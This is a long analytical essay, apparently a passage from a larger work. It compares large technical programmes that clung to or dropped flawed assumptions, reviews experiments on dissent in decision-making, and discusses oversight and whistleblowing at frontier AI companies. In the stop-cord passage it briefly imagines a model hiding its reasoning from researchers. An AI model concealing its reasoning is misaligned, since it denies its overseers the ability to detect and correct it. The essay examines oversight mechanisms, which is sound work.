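With $\Delta K$ = \$1,000, $r$ = 10% and $f$ = 90%, the extra capital cost is about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A kilogram of natural uranium yields about 47,000 kilowatt-hours in an ordinary reactor, so even a breeder that needed no new uranium would break even only at a uranium price of about \$600 a kilogram. Apart from two peaks, the price since 1970 had been below \$50. The \$1,000 assumption also favours breeders, because demonstration plants typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as water-cooled ones.

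Critics made several of these points while the programme was at its height. *Science* reported criticism of its management in 1971, and two economic critiques appeared in 1974. The AEC had produced three cost-benefit studies, each of which favoured the breeder by using what Cochran and colleagues call unrealistic assumptions. The third appeared in a draft environmental statement, after a court ruled in 1973 that the AEC had to prepare one. Until late 1975, officials assumed that within 15 years a breeder would cost no more to build than an ordinary reactor. By 1977 they expected it to always cost 25% to 75% more.

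That didn't end the programme. The planned demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee had an estimated cost of \$699 million in 1972, \$1.7 billion in 1974 and more than \$4 billion in 1983. Jimmy Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, but Congress kept funding it, and Ronald Reagan restarted the licensing process in 1981. By then conservatives had joined the opposition. A study for the Heritage Foundation found that breeders would break even only if uranium cost nearly 18 times its price at the time. Congress cut off the money in October 1983, after the project had spent about \$1.7 billion.

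Policymakers abandoned the fourth assumption faster, at least in Washington, after an event that was much harder to dispute than a forecast. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from its breeder programme, and within three years Presidents Ford and Carter had turned against the commercial use of plutonium in the United States.

Other countries had made the same assumptions and seen much the same evidence, but stopped at different times. Britain shut its last breeder in 1994. France gave up Superphénix, the only commercial-sized breeder, in 1998, after it had produced less than 7% of its possible output. Japan's Monju reactor ran for about a year before a sodium fire in 1995, and the government didn't decide to scrap it until 2016. Cochran and colleagues explain that Japan was reluctant to end the programme because breeders were the ultimate justification for its plants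 that extract plutonium from used fuel. Russia and India kept building breeders, partly because they still feared a uranium shortage.

In the United States, supporters proposed using sodium-cooled reactors to burn up long-lived waste instead of breeding fuel. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1996 that this would cost a great deal for marginal benefits, but the second Bush administration took up the idea ten years later.

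Western governments and Japan reported spending about \$50 billion on fission and breeder research between 1974 and 2007, though that total includes work on ordinary reactors. Superphénix alone cost an estimated \$14 billion. The programmes also left about 250 tonnes of separated plutonium that could be used in weapons. Research on breeders was reasonable insurance while nobody knew how much uranium there was, but the AEC's timetable for putting breeders into commercial use in the 1980s is harder to defend, because it made sense only if the forecast was right.

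### The Space Shuttle

Nixon rejected NASA's plans for space stations and a voyage to Mars, which left the Shuttle with nothing to service. NASA then justified the Shuttle as a way to save money. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the agency argued that a reusable vehicle would launch every satellite the country needed, about 50 flights a year. At the start of 1972, NASA told the White House that it could develop the Shuttle for \$5.15 billion and that each flight would cost \$7.7 million.

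In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) worked out the Shuttle's economic case for NASA. Their lower forecast was 514 flights between 1979 and 1990, or about 43 a year. That was below the level of American activity in the late 1960s, which they put at the equivalent of 61 Shuttle flights a year. They expected the biggest savings to come from bringing satellites back to Earth, repairing them and launching them again. They also stated explicitly that the benefits depended on how often the Shuttle flew.

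The Shuttle's cost per flight depended on how many flights it made. The General Accounting Office's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), an audit for Congress, puts development and procurement at about \$8.1 billion. That is \$14 million a flight over the 581 flights NASA was then planning. The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times, which would bring the same total to \$60 million a flight, excluding operating costs such as fuel.

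Senator Walter Mondale had asked GAO for the audit. During the audit, NASA raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779 and its estimated savings from \$5.2 billion to \$16 billion. GAO replied that the number of flights might be even more uncertain than the cost of the vehicle, and that it couldn't tell whether the Shuttle would save money. It also doubted that five Shuttles would be enough. NASA expected to lose at most one in the first 1,000 flights, but comparisons with airliners and an experimental rocket plane suggested one or two losses in 581 flights, and a comparison with a military jet suggested about twelve.

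NASA answered that economics had never been the main reason for building the Shuttle. That may well have been true of Nixon, who liked the prospect of aerospace jobs in an election year and wanted the United States to keep sending people into space. Officials in his budget office knew the cost estimates were too optimistic, but they lost the argument. Showing that the stated reason for a programme is false won't stop it if the people in charge want it for other reasons.

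By 1985 the operating forecasts had failed. The Shuttle flew nine times that year, its most ever. Engineers had planned to get it ready for its next flight in 10 working days, but it was taking an average of 67 days. A flight cost over \$140 million, seven times the promised figure after allowing for inflation. Development, by contrast, cost only 15% more than NASA had estimated.

Reagan had declared the Shuttle "fully operational" in July 1982, after four flights that had not shown it to be as dependable as the phrase implied. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the declaration came so early because NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would have to wait while the Shuttle still counted as experimental, and because Europe's Ariane rocket was competing to launch commercial satellites.

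*Challenger* broke apart on the 25th Space Shuttle flight, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

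For the main engines alone, he collected these estimates of failure on a flight:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were far more confident than Marshall's, so the division wasn't simply between engineers and managers.

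The flight record did little to show which figure was right. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was $0.99^{24}$, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the chance was almost 100%. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. But people inside NASA treated the record as strong evidence. The rubber seals in the booster rockets had come back partly eroded from several flights. Because the hot gas had burned only a third of the way through one of them, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all.

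He found a similar drift in the rules for the engines. At first, NASA let an engine part fly for half as long as two test samples had run without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit became 1,375 seconds. Later, some officials argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke. Each change had a justification, but together the changes removed the safety margin. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

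After the accident, the government dropped part of the founding assumption. Reagan ended the Shuttle's commercial launches, and the military moved nearly all its satellites to ordinary rockets. But NASA continued to treat the Shuttle as operational. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* reports that a safety panel had warned against this in 1985 and that another review repeated the warning in 1999. In the 1990s the Shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40%, and NASA handed Shuttle operations to a contractor, according to FlightGlobal's *The Columbia Shuttle disaster was a symptom of the USA's lack of a clear vision for the future of human spaceflight*.

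*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* lists the compromises NASA made to get the Shuttle approved and the mistaken view of it as operational among the accident's organisational causes. The Board attributed that view partly to the skill of the staff, who had made flying the Shuttle look easy.

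Two losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 68, very close to the more pessimistic engineers' estimates. *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates* cites policy researcher Roger Pielke's projection that the programme would cost about \$173 billion over its lifetime, or roughly \$1.3 billion a flight. The Shuttle did useful things no other vehicle could do at the time, such as repairing the Hubble telescope and carrying large parts of the International Space Station. But it flew four or five times a year, and nobody had approved it on that basis.

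### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. Kazuhiro Fuchi led its Tokyo institute, ICOT, which brought together researchers from the country's main electronics companies. The early plans included machines that would translate between languages, understand speech and give expert advice.

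ICOT assumed that logic programming was the right basis for its work. In logic programming, people give the computer facts and rules, and it works out what follows. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. ICOT also assumed that such programs would need special hardware, with many processors making inferences at the same time. It measured progress in logical inferences per second.

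A well-known objection came before the project. In a 1973 report for the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill argued that AI programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities exploded. Faster hardware does little to solve this. If each extra fact doubles the search, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more facts, since $2^{10}$ is about 1,000. Theorem-proving programs run into the same problem with the mutilated checkerboard.

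In 1987 a more damaging objection came from Drew McDermott, who had spent years trying to express common sense in logic. He argued in a paper that the effort had largely failed because most everyday reasoning isn't deduction. Around the same time, the market for computers built specially to run AI programs collapsed, as ordinary workstations became just as fast and much cheaper. Neural networks were also attracting new interest.

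ICOT stayed with logic and special hardware. It made some large changes within that approach, including removing from its parallel programming language the automatic search for alternative answers that had attracted many people to logic programming. By 1992 it had built working parallel machines with impressive inference speeds, but hardly anyone had a use for them. The ministry had spent about \$400 million. It gave the software away, and a short follow-up project adapted ICOT's language to run on ordinary computers instead of its special hardware. The ministry's next computing programme included neural networks.

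As its defenders say, the project trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists and produced good research on parallel programming. But \$400 million of funding would train many people whatever they worked on, so the defence needs a comparison with what the same researchers would have achieved on something else, and nobody can make that comparison with any confidence. Defenders can also say that ICOT was partly right, because AI did turn out to need enormous numbers of processors working in parallel on specialised chips, though these chips multiply matrices rather than prove theorems.

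The mistake did little damage compared with the Shuttle's, mainly because the project had an end date. In 1992 the ministry only had to decide against another ten years of the same work, which it could do without persuading anybody that the founding assumption was false.

### The plutonium gun at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, began work in 1943. Its scientists planned to use two possible fuels, uranium-235 and plutonium, in the same way. A gun would fire one piece of fuel into another, and together the pieces would be enough for an explosive chain reaction.

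This works only if no stray neutron starts the reaction while the pieces are still coming together. If one does, the bomb blows itself apart with little force. When an average of $m$ stray neutrons arrive during that time, the chance that none arrives is $e^{-m}$. With an invented value of $m$ = 0.2, the bomb would work properly 82% of the time. With five times as many neutrons, it would work only 37% of the time, and with fifty times as many, almost never.

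The scientists thought of stray neutrons mainly as a purity problem, since light elements mixed in with the plutonium would produce them, and chemists were working hard to remove those elements. In March 1943 Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had warned of another source. Plutonium made in a reactor would contain some plutonium-240, a slightly heavier form whose atoms might split spontaneously and release neutrons. Nobody could check this then, because the only plutonium in existence was a tiny amount made in cyclotrons.

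The first samples of reactor-made plutonium reached Los Alamos in the spring of 1944. In April, Emilio Segrè's group found about five times as much spontaneous fission in them as in plutonium made in a cyclotron. The rate would be even higher in plutonium from the much larger reactors being built at Hanford in Washington State, because it would spend longer in them. The chemists had been working to purify the plutonium, but purification could not remove plutonium-240, the isotope responsible, because it is chemically the same as the rest.

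Further measurements by Segrè's group confirmed the result. On 17 July 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, met General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, and other senior scientists and officials, and they gave up the plutonium gun. That left implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides much faster than a gun could bring two pieces together. Seth Neddermeyer had argued for implosion since April 1943 and worked on it with a small team while most of his colleagues doubted it. It had gained better-known supporters by early 1944, but it was still far from working.

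Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within weeks. The scientists successfully tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, almost exactly a year after the decision. If they had kept trying to improve the gun, Hanford would have produced plutonium that nobody could use. The gun design still worked for uranium, so the work on it wasn't wasted.

### The route to the Moon

When Kennedy promised in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, NASA's engineers were mostly considering two ways of doing it. One was to send a single spacecraft straight there on a rocket larger than the eventual Saturn V. The other was to launch the spacecraft in parts and put them together in Earth orbit. In both plans, the whole ship that brought the crew home would land on the Moon.

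John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, argued for leaving most of it in orbit around the Moon. Two astronauts would go down in a small lander, come back up and rejoin the main ship. Others had suggested the idea before, and some of his colleagues at Langley had worked on it independently. The case for it comes from the rocket equation,

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}=e^{\Delta v/v_e},$$

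where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the masses before and after burning fuel, $\Delta v$ is the change in speed and $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a total of about 3.8 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of about 3.05, the ratio is 3.5, so every kilogram that makes the round trip needs another 2.5 kilograms of fuel. The capsule that brought the Apollo astronauts home weighed about 5.6 tonnes. Leaving it in orbit therefore saved about 14 tonnes of fuel, when the Saturn V could send only about 45 tonnes towards the Moon. The fuel for the trip home could stay in orbit too.

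Most people at NASA disliked the idea because the two craft would have to meet and dock a quarter of a million miles from Earth. If they failed, the astronauts in the lander would die. No two spacecraft had yet docked. At a meeting in December 1960, Max Faget, one of NASA's leading spacecraft designers, said that Houbolt's figures were false.

Houbolt kept presenting his case to committees, and in November 1961 he bypassed several managers and wrote to Robert Seamans, NASA's third most senior official. "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" he asked. Seamans passed the letter to the office in charge of human spaceflight. Joseph Shea, a systems engineer who had just arrived there and had no attachment to either of the other plans, took the idea seriously and ordered comparative studies. Faget's group changed its mind over the winter. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, whose centre in Alabama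 had the most to lose because it had favoured assembly in Earth orbit, backed Houbolt's plan in June 1962. NASA announced its choice on 11 July.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still thought choosing lunar orbit rendezvous was a mistake and argued with NASA's leaders about it in front of the president that September. Apollo 11 used the method to land in July 1969, but that doesn't prove Wiesner wrong about everything. Assembly in Earth orbit might also have worked, though probably later and with two large rockets for every mission. NASA's change of plan was a technical bet, since astronauts didn't dock two craft in orbit until March 1966. Historians disagree about how much difference Houbolt made, because the Houston engineers had their own reasons to want a small, specialised lander.

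### Why did two change course?

| Programme | Evidence against the assumption | Who could act on it | Alternative | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder reactors, United States | Forecasts that events slowly overtook | AEC, president and Congress, often in disagreement | Water-cooled reactors, already in use | About 12 years from the first published criticism to cancellation |
| Space Shuttle | Disputed forecasts, then a low flight rate | NASA, White House and Congress, which had other reasons to continue | Expendable rockets, already in use | About 13 years from the 1973 audit to a partial change |
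| Fifth Generation | No single test; cheaper ordinary computers | The ministry and ICOT | Ordinary computers; neural networks still weak | None until the planned end |
| Plutonium gun | A repeated physical measurement | Oppenheimer and Groves | Implosion, unproven | 3 months |
| Lunar landing | Calculations that experts disputed | Seamans, Shea and the heads of NASA's centres | A detailed proposal | About 19 months from Houbolt's clash with Faget |

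Segrè's measurement was the clearest and led to the quickest change. It left very little to argue about, since the neutrons came from the plutonium itself and the laboratory couldn't get rid of them. But a programme can revise its assumptions without such a measurement. Houbolt had only calculations, which his opponents disputed, and NASA still changed its mind in under two years.

It also helped that a few people could make the decision, as Oppenheimer and Groves could in one meeting. Rickover dropped sodium from his submarines while the AEC continued with it for decades. The breeder needed money from Congress every year, so Congress could stop it, but its supporters also had another chance to save it there when a president turned against it.

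The alternatives were readier in the programmes that failed to change. Utilities were already running water-cooled reactors, and expendable rockets were launching satellites regularly. In the programmes that did change, implosion barely worked in 1944, and the lunar lander existed only on paper. So having an alternative isn't enough to make a programme change. NASA even weakened its own alternative. *Space Shuttle*, its 1972 description of the project, says the Shuttle would replace most of the expendable rockets then in use. After *Challenger*, there weren't enough expendable rockets.

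A better explanation may be what the organisation stood to lose. Giving up the plutonium gun rescued the bomb project and the enormous investment at Hanford, and choosing lunar orbit rendezvous made NASA more likely to keep Kennedy's promise. In both cases, people could abandon the assumption without giving up their goals. But if uranium was plentiful, the country had no urgent need for a breeder programme, and if the Shuttle was going to fly only a few times a year, its economic case disappeared. The people who had to admit the mistake would have been arguing against their own programme, so they tended to look for another purpose for it, such as burning waste, keeping Americans in space or training computer scientists.

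The Manhattan Project, to which Los Alamos belonged, offers a way to check this, because the same people also faced evidence against its original purpose. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one. The project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of the year, apparently the only scientist at Los Alamos to leave for that reason. The laboratory had given up its gun in three months, but evidence that its original purpose had gone changed almost nothing. (By then the government had another purpose for the bomb, the war with Japan.)

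Frontier AI developers have shown much the same pattern so far, and if it holds, they will revise their methods much sooner than their reasons for existing. When OpenAI moved its training offline, it was protecting its ability to keep training, as Los Alamos had protected its plutonium. The belief that powerful AI is coming anyway is more like the AEC's forecast of demand, because a cautious company that gave up this belief would have to ask why it was building frontier models at all.

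### What can five cases prove?

Once a programme has failed, it is easy to find someone who warned about it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that disasters such as *Challenger* are rarely freak accidents, because people usually knew about the danger beforehand and didn't act on it. That is a fair description of disasters, but it doesn't show how often people knew about a danger, didn't act on it, and nothing happened.

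The difference matters a lot to a manager who has just heard a warning. Suppose 20 out of 100 programmes have a false founding assumption. Serious critics warn 18 of those 20, but they also warn 48 of the 80 sound programmes. An investigator who studies only the 20 programmes with false assumptions will find that 90% were warned. But of the 66 programmes that were warned, only 18, or 27%, have a false assumption.

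Sound programmes can have serious critics. Prominent astronomers opposed the American gravitational-wave detector LIGO in the early 1990s, and its first instruments observed on and off from 2002 to 2010 without detecting anything. The government kept funding it and had spent about \$1 billion by the time LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015. In 2011, a writer could have cited LIGO as another example of people refusing to face the evidence. Houbolt's opponents were serious critics too, and if a lander had failed to dock in 1969, historians would now be citing Faget's objections as correct.

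Forecasts written at the time are less open to this objection, because nobody could adjust them later to fit the outcome. In 1974 the AEC published its figure for 2008, and GAO questioned the number of Shuttle flights eight years before the first launch. But someone still has to choose which forecasts to quote, and critics of large programmes have made many bad ones.

The comparison between the five cases is weaker still. Suppose a feature unrelated to success is present in exactly two of the five programmes. There are ten possible pairs, so the feature has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the two that changed course. Checking five unrelated features of this kind gives a $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%, chance of finding at least one perfect match. This problem applies to the idea that organisations protect their purpose as much as to any other explanation. The German bomb case helps a little, because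 it compares two decisions by the same project, but it was also chosen with knowledge of the outcome.

Researchers could do better by taking every large programme that a government approved in a given period, copying its assumptions from the original documents, and having people who didn't know the outcome judge when the evidence no longer supported them. The breeder programmes come slightly closer to this, because several countries began with nearly the same assumptions and the cases weren't chosen by which countries stopped early. But the countries watched one another and shared technology, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests.

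## Does dissent change technical decisions?

People like to tell stories of dissent such as John Houbolt's letter to Robert Seamans, because Houbolt was right and NASA listened. Such stories can't show whether objecting usually improves decisions, but experimenters can test this by assigning an objector to some groups and not to others. Objectors can change a decision by telling people something they hadn't considered, or by putting pressure on them, for instance by threatening to resign. The experiments are almost entirely about arguments, whereas much of the dissent in AI companies has worked through pressure.

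### Assigned opponents

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan asked small groups of business students to recommend a strategy for a company in a case study. They compared three procedures:

1. **Consensus.** Members discussed the case freely until everyone accepted a recommendation.
2. **Devil's advocacy.** Half the group wrote a recommendation and listed the assumptions behind it. The other half attacked both, and the first half revised them until everyone was satisfied.
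3. **Dialectical inquiry.** The second half also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The two halves then debated, agreed on which assumptions to keep, and wrote a plan based on those.

Judges thought that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, two kinds of organised conflict, both produced better assumptions and recommendations than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

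*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers, and both conflict methods again beat consensus. The finding about satisfaction is less certain. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) used the same design in a business game with 16 groups of students and eight of managers, and participants preferred the conflict methods. Chanin and Simko also credited dialectical inquiry with better long-term planning, but they measured this by how much a group spent on factories and research, and a company can easily spend too much on both.

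Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people decided better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's unchallenged recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from a fifty-year period and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies favoured dialectical inquiry. The experiments deserve more weight here because a company that tries a method rarely has a comparison group. But Fjermestad also notes that the experiments leave out leadership. Students in a laboratory don't have to criticise the work of someone who decides their pay.

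Dialectical inquiry has an advantage over devil's advocacy for testing founding assumptions, because it requires someone to build a plan on the opposite assumption. In the mutilated checkerboard problem, a devil's advocate might complain that the group was laying its dominoes carelessly. Someone using dialectical inquiry would have to start from the assumption that the dominoes can't cover the board, and would probably look for a proof.

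### Real disagreement

Dissent may be more effective when the dissenter believes it than when someone is assigned to argue it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. The real dissenters stimulated more and better solutions than any of the advocates. This may be because, as an earlier study suggested, a devil's advocate mainly leads people to think of further support for what they already believe.

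Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) says role-play appeals to people because they want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike it brings. If Nemeth and colleagues are right, a company can't get those benefits without some conflict and dislike.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether real disagreement also leads to the right answer. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. The experimenters gave each student only some of these facts, in a pattern called a hidden profile, so that most students initially preferred a wrong candidate. They then grouped the students based on these preferences.

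| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Having a dissenter helped even when the dissenter was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one unanimous group, the members told one another whom they preferred, saw that they agreed, and ended the discussion without mentioning any facts.

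The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is quite uncertain because the samples are small. The gap between 7% and 26% is 19 percentage points, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 35 points. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in their original 1985 experiment. The 62% may also slightly overstate the benefit of a correct dissenter, since the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who preferred the best candidate, and the students who did may have been better judges.

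Real disagreement also helped in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported the option they preferred, and disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In a related experiment on escalation of commitment, groups escalated less when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. A company could therefore reasonably use a devil's advocate in addition to real dissent, but a devil's advocate would be a poor substitute for it.

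Real dissent may be hard to find in a company that mostly attracts people who believe in its approach. If 78% of its researchers do, as in the earlier hiring example, a randomly chosen team of three has a 47% chance ($0.78^3$) of containing no doubters. If 95% do, the chance is 86%. Dissent in these experiments helped groups use facts that their members already had, so it can't do much for a company in which nobody has the relevant fact.

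### The premortem

A premortem tries to get objections from people who would normally keep quiet. The psychologist Gary Klein, who developed it, described roughly these steps:

1. The leader explains the plan.
2. Everyone imagines that it has been carried out and has failed completely.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down reasons for the failure.
4. The leader goes round the room, taking one reason at a time from each person until the list is complete.
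5. The team uses the list to improve the plan.

Writing alone stops people from copying the first speaker, and a doubter who mentions a weakness is only doing what the leader asked.

Advocates of the method sometimes overstate what the tests measured. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington counted how many reasons people gave for an event, but didn't check whether the reasons were correct. Klein cited the experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Mitchell and colleagues also found that being certain of the outcome mattered more than imagining looking back on it.

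In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem. They had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods, including listing arguments for and against it. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident before, and the experiment couldn't show whether the premortem led to better plans.

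A premortem can reveal a false founding assumption if a participant already half suspects it. Otherwise, people tend to imagine failures that fit the existing representation of the problem. Someone told to imagine that a month of laying dominoes had failed might write that the team wasn't systematic enough, or that it should have used a computer.

### When staff speak up

In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin reported that 85% of the 40 employees they interviewed had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and some thought speaking up would make no difference.

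Managers' behavior seems to affect how much staff speak up. James Detert and Ethan Burris studied an American restaurant chain and found that staff made more suggestions to managers they considered open to ideas, apparently because speaking up felt safer. This is a correlation, so it's possible that good suggestions make managers more open.

It is also hard to judge a company by how many objections it receives. Amy Edmondson expected the best hospital nursing teams to make the fewest medication errors, but they reported more than other teams did. She concluded that their members were more willing to talk about mistakes. If an AI company has no recorded objections to a training run, the plan may be excellent, or staff may be afraid to object.

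Giving junior staff the power to act is one way to make speaking up easier. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord that stops it. She recommends that a possible government project to build AGI similarly let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, with longer halts needing approval from increasingly senior people. She recognises that someone could use this power for sabotage, though requiring senior approval within an hour or so would limit the damage.

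The comparison with Toyota has limits. A worker can show a supervisor a badly fitted door, and they can usually settle the matter quickly, but a researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its reasoning may need weeks of experiments to find out. The right to stop a run will do little good if managers restart it whenever the researcher can't prove the danger within a day.

### Official dissent channels

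Some US government agencies have formal procedures for employees who disagree with a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes procedures that only report a disagreement to leaders from those that try to resolve it. She thinks an AI project needs the second kind, which agencies tend to use for technical disputes.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, lets diplomats send objections to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff. The staff are supposed to acknowledge each objection within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but nobody has to change the policy in response.

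In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama didn't order any. In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to ask for a faster evacuation. The next day, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but that was too soon for the message to have been the main cause. The Taliban took Kabul a month later. The embassy staff were right and their leaders read the warning, but it's hard to identify anything the leaders did differently because of it.

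The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tries to resolve disagreements by letting employees submit a "differing professional opinion." A panel of three reviews it, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the employee's chain of command. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a surrogate can represent an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

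The agency sets target dates for the stages, but a decision about a training run could not wait nearly as long as a difficult case can take. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed the objection. The plant kept running, and there has not yet been a large earthquake to test whether he was right.

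There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how often either channel has changed a decision, and one would be hard to interpret. If managers rejected 95% of objections, they might be ignoring good arguments, or most of the arguments might be weak. Employees also tend to use a formal channel only after ordinary discussion has failed, so it receives the disagreements that are hardest to settle.

Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using these channels, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, and retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. Anonymity helps less in a specialised field, because if only four people understand a part of a training run, their manager can probably guess which of them objected.

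### The right to criticise an AI company

In May 2024, Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released former employees from them. In June, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

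California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing some of these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and pass the reports to senior officers and directors at least once a quarter.

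"Reasonable cause to believe" is a useful standard for whistleblower protection. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that federal protection for contractors requires a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove before an AI system has done any harm.

But SB 53 has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher who notices a danger may not qualify. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or independent evaluators. It also offers little protection to someone who objects that the company has misunderstood the problem. A researcher who believes that alignment research will never keep up with pretraining may be right, but probably can't point to a specific danger or a broken law.

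### A resignation and three firings

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to an Irish Times article first published by the New York Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another was glad that Coxon had made the chat public.

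So Coxon didn't tell these colleagues anything new, but he may have made it easier for them to say the same thing outside the company. Within days, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted similar worries. Six people told the newspaper that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. "All" may be an exaggeration, because the article is based on interviews with a dozen employees, and people in a group chat about AI safety are not a random sample of staff.

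OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, on 1 October, together with Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. The dissenters had seemed fairly safe on 11 September, when Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes OpenAI's first explanation for firing three safety researchers, that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The researchers replied with an open letter to the board and several safety committees. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they feared the dismissals had discouraged people from openly disagreeing about safety. OpenAI answered on 9 October that it had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described,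 and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* gives that statement at length but doesn't explain what the further breach was.

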